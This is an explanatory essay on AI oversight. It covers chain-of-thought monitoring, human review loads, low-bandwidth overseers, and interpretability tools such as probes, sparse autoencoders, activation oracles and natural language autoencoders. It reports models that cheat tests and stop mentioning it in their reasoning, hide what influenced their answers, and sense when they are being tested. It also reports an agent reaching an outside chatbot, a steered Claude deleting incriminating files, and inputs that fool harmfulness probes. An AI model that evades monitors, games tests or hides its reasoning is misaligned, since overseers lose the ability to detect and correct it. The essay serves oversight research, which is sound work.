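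Reasoning can reveal an attempt to cheat that left no trace in the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plans to exploit a test and fails. Its code and command log look acceptable, and only the reasoning shows what it was trying to do. Final answers alone reveal even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open models answered questions that came with misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its answer left this out 55.4% of the time. The hint was mentioned in the answer but not the reasoning in only 0.5% of cases.

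Seeing the reasoning helps a monitor less when the actions already reveal the cheating. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) cites a test on command-line tasks in which removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's AUC only from 0.97 to 0.92. But an average like this can hide the cases that matter most. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, Science News, September 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter find that about 77% of the cheating in their data shows in the actions alone. An overseer needs the reasoning to catch the other 23%, but in those cases innocent-sounding reasoning easily misleads the monitor.

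OpenAI's 2025 experiment also showed how developers can lose the advantage of seeing a model's reasoning. When the researchers trained the model heavily with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the result with open models, including on a task where cheating was the only way to earn a reward.

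### Reading everything and missing the reason

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested how much a model's reasoning reveals when nobody asks the model to hide anything. They gave seven models ordinary tasks, such as choosing between two flights, and added an irrelevant detail that tended to sway the choice. For example, the user might mention that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In another version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning, knowing exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

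| Task | Model told to act on the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing, with an instruction to focus on the substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

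(On the multiple-choice questions, the "detail" was a pattern in the positions of the right answers in earlier examples.)

The models were poor at keeping an instruction secret, but in two of the four tasks they rarely mentioned a detail that had swayed them if nobody had drawn attention to it. The last column should worry developers, because telling the models to consider only practical matters such as price and timing barely changed how often the detail swayed them but removed most of the remaining evidence of its influence. If the property company told its repair agent to choose plumbers on price and availability, the agent might still favour Harris Plumbing because a tenant once called the firm friendly, and its reasoning might mention only price and availability.

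The models date from 2025, and for three of them the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning. In one variant, a model had to trace a chain of facts scattered through the prompt before it could act on the detail, and detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. This fits the argument that models reveal more when they have to work something out in writing.

A monitor can fail even when the reasoning it reads is honest. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges that could see the correct answers to security problems but still failed because the material was too hard. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that AI monitors sometimes catch more when given less information.

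### A formula for apartment prices

People can have the same difficulty. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some saw the model's formula. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight.

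The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but near the end participants saw one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information to notice the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see the formula. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

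The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants got a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. Seeing it also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

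Transparency did help in that people who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The researchers had also used the formula to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. Such detail can be useful to someone with time to study a system, but someone checking its outputs one after another may need a warning more.

These participants were members of the public, and a price formula is far simpler than an agent's transcript. Some research on operators of automated systems is more encouraging. In an experiment published in 2016, people directed unmanned vehicles with an assistant that recommended two plans for each mission and was wrong three times in eight. They chose better when the screen also showed the assistant's reasons and uncertainty, and they took no longer. This may be because those reasons concerned the decision at hand, whereas the apartment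 formula was the same on every screen.

### Sixty readers for a day's text

Suppose a company's agents write ten million tokens a day, or about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it all takes

7,500,000 / 250 = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours.

Reading ten million tokens would take more than 60 people a full day's work without a break, and the next morning they would have another ten million to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident held just a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 years to read them.

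An AI monitor can reduce how much people have to read. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. If the ten million tokens come in 200 transcripts of equal length, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and reading them would take 25 hours, which is work for three or four people.

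Those people would have a discouraging job, though. If one transcript in a thousand contains real misbehaviour, they will find a real case about once every five days, among about 50 false alarms. A higher alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Asking monitors to quote evidence helped them catch safety violations, but it also led them to mistake innocent text for wrongdoing.

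### What happened when the work doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a software company whose reviewers came under this kind of pressure. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

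The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of all changes without comment, but a typical reviewer was giving about twice as many of these approvals as before.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the lost attention, the earlier comments had caught little that mattered, or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, since counts of undone changes miss many defects. They also cite a warning from automation research that operators who can't keep up with a system gradually come to rely on it too much.

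Review of AI-generated changes looks limited elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI, but the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with it. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI's work.

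Many developers already read selectively. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

### Overseers who see only small pieces

Besides volume, another reason to show an overseer less is that an agent's words can influence whoever reads them. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from the Hugging Face investigators that their AI reader would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A capable system might produce that effect on purpose, and it could mislead an overseer in any message long enough to explain a plan properly.

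In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. He proposes having a large group break a big question into simpler pieces, which he hopes will make the group harder to attack than any of its members. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes two kinds of overseer that could do this work. A high-bandwidth overseer accepts any request in ordinary language, while a low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a finite set.

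If the set of possible inputs is small enough, people can test all of them in advance. A 20-bit input has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million. At ten seconds each, people could try every one in about 2,900 hours and find any that provoke a bad response. A 200-token message has up to about 2³⁴⁰⁰ possible values, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction.

One overseer of the repair agent might see only the quote and the invoice and say whether they match. Another might see only the date of the visit and the days when the tenant is home. Neither reads the agent's explanation, so the agent can't talk them into a bad decision. But if it overpays the same firm slightly on 500 jobs, nobody will notice unless the people who divided up the work included a step that adds up the payments.

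The cryptographer Wei Dai, who discussed the idea with Christiano, worried about mistakes of this kind. Dividing a task into pieces is like programming, and an attack could exploit an error in the division even if every overseer does their piece correctly. Dai also pointed out that the agent doesn't have to intend an attack. Training favours whatever scores well, so the agent could learn a line of thought about an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, and an overseer who searched its reasoning for hostile plans would find none.

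Low-bandwidth overseers would also be less capable. For example, someone who sees a sentence in fragments will translate it worse than someone who reads the whole sentence. Other participants in the discussion doubted that such overseers could compete with less cautious designs. Developers can take a milder precaution now. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, advises them to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted input, and to protect the software that records and displays it as they would any security system.

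### The tenant's privacy

An overseer who sees more of an agent's work also sees more of the people it deals with. The repair agent's file contains a photo of the tenant's kitchen, the address, and the fact that the tenant is away on Thursday, all of which could help a burglar. Keeping more copies of such files for audits and letting more people read them increases the risk of leaks and misuse. European data-protection law also requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, which makes it hard to justify keeping everything just in case.

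Making data readable to overseers can worsen the intrusion on privacy. A person can't interpret raw Wi-Fi signals, but a tool that turned them into a picture for the overseer might show the neighbours moving behind a wall.

Summaries can reduce the problem. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without showing analysts the conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small, and a model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group. An analyst might learn that many people want help with letters to their landlords without seeing any of the letters.

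Anthropic reported that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so someone reading them one at a time could easily have missed the pattern. But the minimum group size that protects users also hides rare events, so a summary like this would probably not reveal a single bribe. An overseer who suspects one needs to open the original record, ideally with a second person's approval and a log of who looked at what.

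### Recording everything and reading some of it

Ten million tokens of text take up about 40 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store, but reading them takes 500 hours, so it makes sense to decide separately what to keep and what to read. Nobody knows in advance which page will matter. In the Hugging Face incident, staff misjudged the early signs, and investigators could return to them later only because the transcripts still existed.

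Overseers can choose some of their reading at random. If they read a fraction *r* of all transcripts and *k* of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, the chance that they read at least one of those is about

1 − (1 − r)^k.

If overseers read a random 1% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 300 transcripts, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once. Random reading is therefore useful for discovering what an agent does often and for checking how much the monitor misses, but it is unlikely to catch a single disaster.

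To intervene in time, the overseer needs a monitor that raises the alarm quickly. Rein describes a case at OpenAI where an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reading more of the transcript might not have shortened that delay, but an automatic pause on serious alarms would have.

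When there is more text than people can read attentively, keeping all of it and reading selectively is better than trying to read everything. Unread text is worth keeping because questions about it often arise later. But the agent must not be able to alter the record or predict what people will read. If a monitor selects what people read based on the agent's reasoning, the agent can steer them away from the evidence with an innocent-sounding explanation. Some passages should therefore be chosen at random, and some because of discrepancies in independent records, such as a payment on a bank statement that matches no invoice.

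A property manager whose agent makes five bookings a day can read them all. Someone also has to check a large payment before it goes out. The company could delete the photos of tenants' kitchens once the repair is done and the time for complaints has passed.

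## Can translation replace legible channels?

Recording everything and reading parts of it later works only if someone can read the record. If an agent reasons in hidden states or sends pieces of its KV cache, the overseer needs a tool that translates these into words. Strength (b) of the requirement accepts opaque channels as long as such a tool exists. Researchers have built several, from detectors for a single concept to models that write paragraphs about another model's computations.

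### Probes and features

A probe takes a hidden state *h* and estimates the probability that some concept is present:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Researchers collect hidden states from examples with and without the concept, then adjust the weights *w* and the number *b* until the probe separates them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on a version of Llama 3 70B, using simple cases of honesty and dishonesty. They then tested the probes on harder cases, such as concealing insider trading. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, but they judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

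Probes take little compute to run, but somebody has to decide what to look for. A probe for deception wouldn't reveal that the repair agent favours Harris Plumbing because a tenant once called the firm friendly.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a concept chosen in advance. They learn a long list of directions *d*, called features, and approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with almost every *a* equal to zero.

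People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes a blind test of this method, in which four teams investigated a model with a planted objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in the automated scorers that developers use in training. Two teams used sparse autoencoders to quickly find features related to those biases, which helped them uncover the objective. A third team succeeded using only text, by searching the training data and starting the model's replies with words that suggested a hidden scratchpad. The fourth team had only an ordinary customer's access and failed.

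### Models that describe another model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about hidden states. Their software takes a hidden state *v* from the target model, rescales it, and adds it to the hidden state *h* at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|.

The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text was positive. The oracles trained on about a million examples with known answers. The researchers then tested them on models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When the secret was an instruction encoded in the prompt, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle is a poor translator because it missed most of the secret words,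 though it had never trained on models that keep secrets.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. One copy of the target model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, measured by

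share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean).

The finished pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect copy.

In one case, a translation led the researchers to evidence that anyone could read. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in another language.

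Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But test prompts also differ from real conversations in content, so the descriptions might partly reflect artificial-looking text rather than a conclusion Claude drew from it.

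Anthropic also repeated the game with the planted objective. An AI auditor using these descriptions found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. If ten auditors worked independently with a 13% chance each, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%.

The company would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

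### What individual neurons do

All these tools add a trained interpreter between the overseer and the model, but recent research suggests people may be able to understand more of the model's own parts. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. Researchers had largely given up on studying neurons one by one because many respond to inputs that seem unrelated.

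In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2% of its poles is more than 60,000.

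In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised subnetworks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

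Anthropic's findings are similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program and to a question about a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but looks like a meaningless mixture if one considers only its inputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

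These results make neurons a serious alternative to learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. But reading a whole computation may get harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

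Overseers could also know what each neuron does without knowing what thousands of them do together. For now, neurons seem most useful for screening and investigation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

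### Suppressing signs of suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A translation matters most when it reveals something that affects what the model does. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. In 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself, the model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time. It took no misaligned actions, meaning actions against the interests or values it was supposed to serve.

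The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's hidden states that might represent this suspicion. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the hidden state after "The following is a real scenario" from the one after "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's hidden states away from one direction at a time at every token:

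h′ = h − c · v.

Here *v* is the direction and *c* is the strength of the push.

| Test | Model normally said it suspected a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage tasks | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

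In one scenario, an AI assistant has shared its company's techniques with students and can delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. The model normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested had influenced its original refusal.

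The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, and that good behaviour in some tests depended partly on them. When the researchers pushed along ten randomly chosen features with the same strength as the others, the model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions. So the strength of the push alone doesn't explain the result. This control is a better comparison for the feature directions than for the four directions made from prompts, whose strengths weren't standardised.

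The model may not misbehave 9% of the time in real use, because the push may have put it into a state that never occurs naturally. In the file-deletion case, it didn't reason aloud about the deletion, which is unusual for this model when it misbehaves, and Anthropic acknowledges that the push may have impaired its reasoning. A direction might also mix suspicion of tests with ethical concern, although the labels and prompts give little sign of this. In an earlier version of the model, the natural strength of four of the features only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong.

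The experiment also doesn't show that the model was deceiving anyone, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. Even with its suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

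### Checking a translation without reading the original

Someone who doubts a translation from Russian can ask another person who reads Russian. Nobody reads hidden states, so an overseer has to judge a translation of them by indirect tests, which a tool like the SmartVault's human simulator might pass.

The autoencoders have a built-in test, which is whether the second copy can rebuild the hidden state from the description. But a description might pass this test without explaining the hidden state, just as a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book without describing its contents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises reconstruction as a criterion for this kind of reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction score does not require a description to be readable or even related in meaning to the hidden state. They keep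 descriptions in plain English by first training the pair on summaries of text and then penalising it for drifting too far.

The score also allows false details. Suppose a hidden state reflects a leaking boiler in Hull, and the description places it in Leeds. If the second copy ignores the city's name, the mistake does not lower the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this gap comes from the objective itself, whatever the model's size. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false details does not fall as training continues. It also reports that broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that claims are more reliable when they recur at neighbouring tokens.

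Researchers are working on better training signals. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward descriptions for fitting the whole range of hidden states they could refer to, instead of a single best guess. This limits the growth of invented claims and keeps the benefits of ordinary training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in other ways, but found that long training could make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

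Planted facts are a more demanding test because the researchers know the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built for studying unspoken suspicion of being tested. The researchers asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment", then reversed the order in case the oracle favoured whichever word came last. Planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones, though, since training that adds one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually clear trace. To reduce this problem, some of the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were trained mostly on ordinary chats.

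An oracle can also get the right answer by recovering text the target model has read. If the target model has just read "the boiler is leaking", the oracle may reconstruct those words from the hidden state and answer from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. An overseer who could already read the text would learn nothing new, and would have little reason to expect the oracle to work on reasoning that nobody wrote down.

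Overseers can also test whether a translation predicts behaviour. If a description shows the repair agent leaning towards Harris Plumbing, the agent should book Harris more often than when the description shows no such preference. A translation can predict correctly but give the wrong reason. For example, the reason in the description may be Harris's friendly staff, when the agent favours the firm because it is first on the list. Rare behaviour is hard to test this way because there are few cases to predict.

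Changing a model's internal state gives better evidence of why it produces an output. When Claude was about to finish a couplet, a description of its internal state suggested that it already planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into internal states, and pushed Claude's state in the direction of the difference. Claude then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time. The edit shows that the description captured something Claude was using, but it can't reveal what the description left out. A strong push can also have side effects, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment showed.

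Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used a similar intervention to check a model's reports about itself. Researchers inserted a known concept into the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. Under some conditions the model detected and named the concept, so those particular reports were more than plausible guesses. A model that can report an inserted concept may still fail to report its own reasons, or withhold them.

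Finally, overseers can compare several tools, which works best when the tools could fail in different ways. A probe and an oracle that both read layer 40 will both miss something that appears only in layer 60. Asking one oracle the same question ten times is an even weaker check, although *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work that found that keeping only recurring answers reduces fabrication. It also cites a study in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. The confidence that models state in words barely predicts whether they are right.

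Every tool should also be tested on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent signs of brain activity. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a tool's explanation of such a network is as convincing as its explanation of a trained model, the latter is weak evidence about the trained model.

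Most of these tests check what a translation includes. Researchers can detect some omissions by planting facts, but only omissions of the facts they thought to plant. An overseer can therefore become fairly confident that a particular claim in a translation is true, but still not know whether the translation left out something important.

### Reading reasoning that never becomes text

Most translation tools come from work on ordinary models, whose hidden states lead to a readable token at the end of each pass. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, relies on this to estimate how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's later output. It averages these estimates over many positions and uses the result to list the words that the hidden state seems to represent. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on an improved version that is better at finding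 the intermediate results a model uses but doesn't write.

Latent reasoning is sometimes readable too. Meta researchers gave their Coconut model a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When they converted its first unwritten step into tokens, the most likely tokens included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3). Either is a sensible first step towards the answer, 540. But people know which intermediate results to expect in a short arithmetic problem, which makes the step easier to interpret.

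Looped models have given less encouraging results. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in the hidden states of one open model and found little evidence of a readable chain of reasoning. What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. The recent neuron findings may not settle the question for commercial models either. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters expects some of Goodfire's methods to transfer, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether they work on designs that companies keep secret.

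Eric Drexler's 2021 report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* proposes a form of communication intermediate between language and raw hidden states. These "quasilinguistic neural representations" use vectors in place of words and a graph in place of grammar. Two agents discussing a repair might send a graph with nodes for the job, the price and the date, and links showing how they relate. Each node would hold a vector that could express more than a word.

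An overseer could see how such a message fits together, translate one node at a time, and compare it with other messages about prices. A KV cache has no such parts to inspect. The vector in a "price" node could still carry a signal about a kickback that a translation misses. Drexler's structure would narrow the search for such a signal, but the overseer would still need a tested translator. Drexler's report is a proposal, and it doesn't show that agents would keep using the nodes for their apparent purpose once training rewarded them only for results.

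### Whether developers can drop text first

Some people at the leading companies expect to rely more on reading internals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that people would have to see inside models much more clearly to address the risk of misaligned behaviour. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to uses that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves far more without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models did. At OpenAI, probes already form the first stage of one monitoring system, and Pachocki has conceded that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed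 acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

The case for translation tools is strong, because a company that required its agents to write every message in English would still need probes to detect what the agents never write. This is a good reason to develop the tools quickly, but it doesn't show that they can replace text.

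Current tools also depend on text. The autoencoders first train on Claude's summaries of ordinary passages, and oracles learn from questions whose answers appear in the source text. Researchers catch invented details by checking translations against the transcript. If developers replaced written reasoning with hidden states, they would lose much of the text they use to train translators and find their mistakes.

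The best translators also take too much computation for routine use. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each hidden state. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer throughout a million-token transcript would take 300 million tokens, and somebody would then have to read the descriptions. Probes need little enough computation to run everywhere, but they can be fooled. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) reports inputs that often cut a harmfulness probe's detection rate from 100% to zero while the model still produced harmful answers 90% of the time. Customers who can't access a model's hidden states can't run any of these tools themselves.

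Oversight experts tend to favour keeping the legible channels. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers design systems to preserve the properties that oversight relies on and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also lowered its ambitions, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering models to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results.

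A developer could test a translator before relying on it by running it on agents that still write to each other in text. The translator would receive only their hidden states, and people would compare its account with the messages. Even if it did well, it might not work on agents trained without text, whose hidden states might develop differently. If it didn't, the developer might have to retrain the agents to get readable reasoning back, perhaps after customers had come to depend on them.

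## What does it cost to keep channels legible?

A developer can keep its agents working in text while it waits for better translators, but it gives up some performance in the meantime if agents that use hidden states would do the same work better. The legibility cost of a channel is the accuracy, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep the channel legible.

### Equal accuracy or equal spending

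There are two ways to measure how much efficiency a system loses when its channels are kept legible. One is to give the legible system more computation until it performs as well as the illegible one, then measure the extra computation it needed. The other is to give both systems the same computation and measure how much less accurate the legible one is.

Suppose one version of an agent reasons in hidden states and another reasons in text (the numbers are illustrative). At 10p a task, they get 80% and 75% of tasks right, so legibility costs 5 percentage points. If each doubling of spending adds 5 points, the text version reaches 80% at 20p a task, so legibility doubles the bill. In general, if the gap is *g* points and each doubling adds *b* points, the legible system needs

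2^(g/b) times as much computation.

Near the limit of what a system can do, doubling the computation might add only one point of accuracy. Making up the same modest loss of 5 points would then take 32 times the computation.

Either measurement needs a fixed standard of legibility, because results based on different standards aren't directly comparable. Researchers don't share a standard. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists studies that tested whether a weak model could reject bad answers, whether an AI judge thought a person could follow the reasoning, and whether people themselves could interpret it.

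Rough figures exist for two of the channels. LatentMAS agents that exchanged caches instead of text gained only about 1.5 points, but they ran about four times as fast. Image classifiers lost 4 to 14 points when trained to ignore fragile features. Most research on this tradeoff concerns written reasoning.

### Running a smaller model for longer

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) measured the cost at equal capability. The researchers built 13 evaluations across 24 environments, of three types:

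- In intervention tests, they change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model.
- In process tests, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer, such as which method it used on a mathematics problem.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to tell whether the result has some property, such as code that cheats its tests.

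The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. If it gives that answer 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, the hint explains only half of the 60%.

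Most of the leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The researchers could also improve monitoring by asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them, which requires extra computation only in the cases where someone asks.

OpenAI's researchers also compared models of different sizes. They found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its chain of thought is easier to monitor. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens per task at 1p per thousand, and the small one needs 4,000 tokens at half the price. The task then costs 2p with the small model and 1p with the large one. OpenAI calls this kind of extra cost a monitorability tax.

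A developer can use a smaller model in place of a larger one only when the smaller model can make up the difference by writing more. On the hardest tasks, it may fail no matter how much it writes, and developers build their largest models for those tasks.

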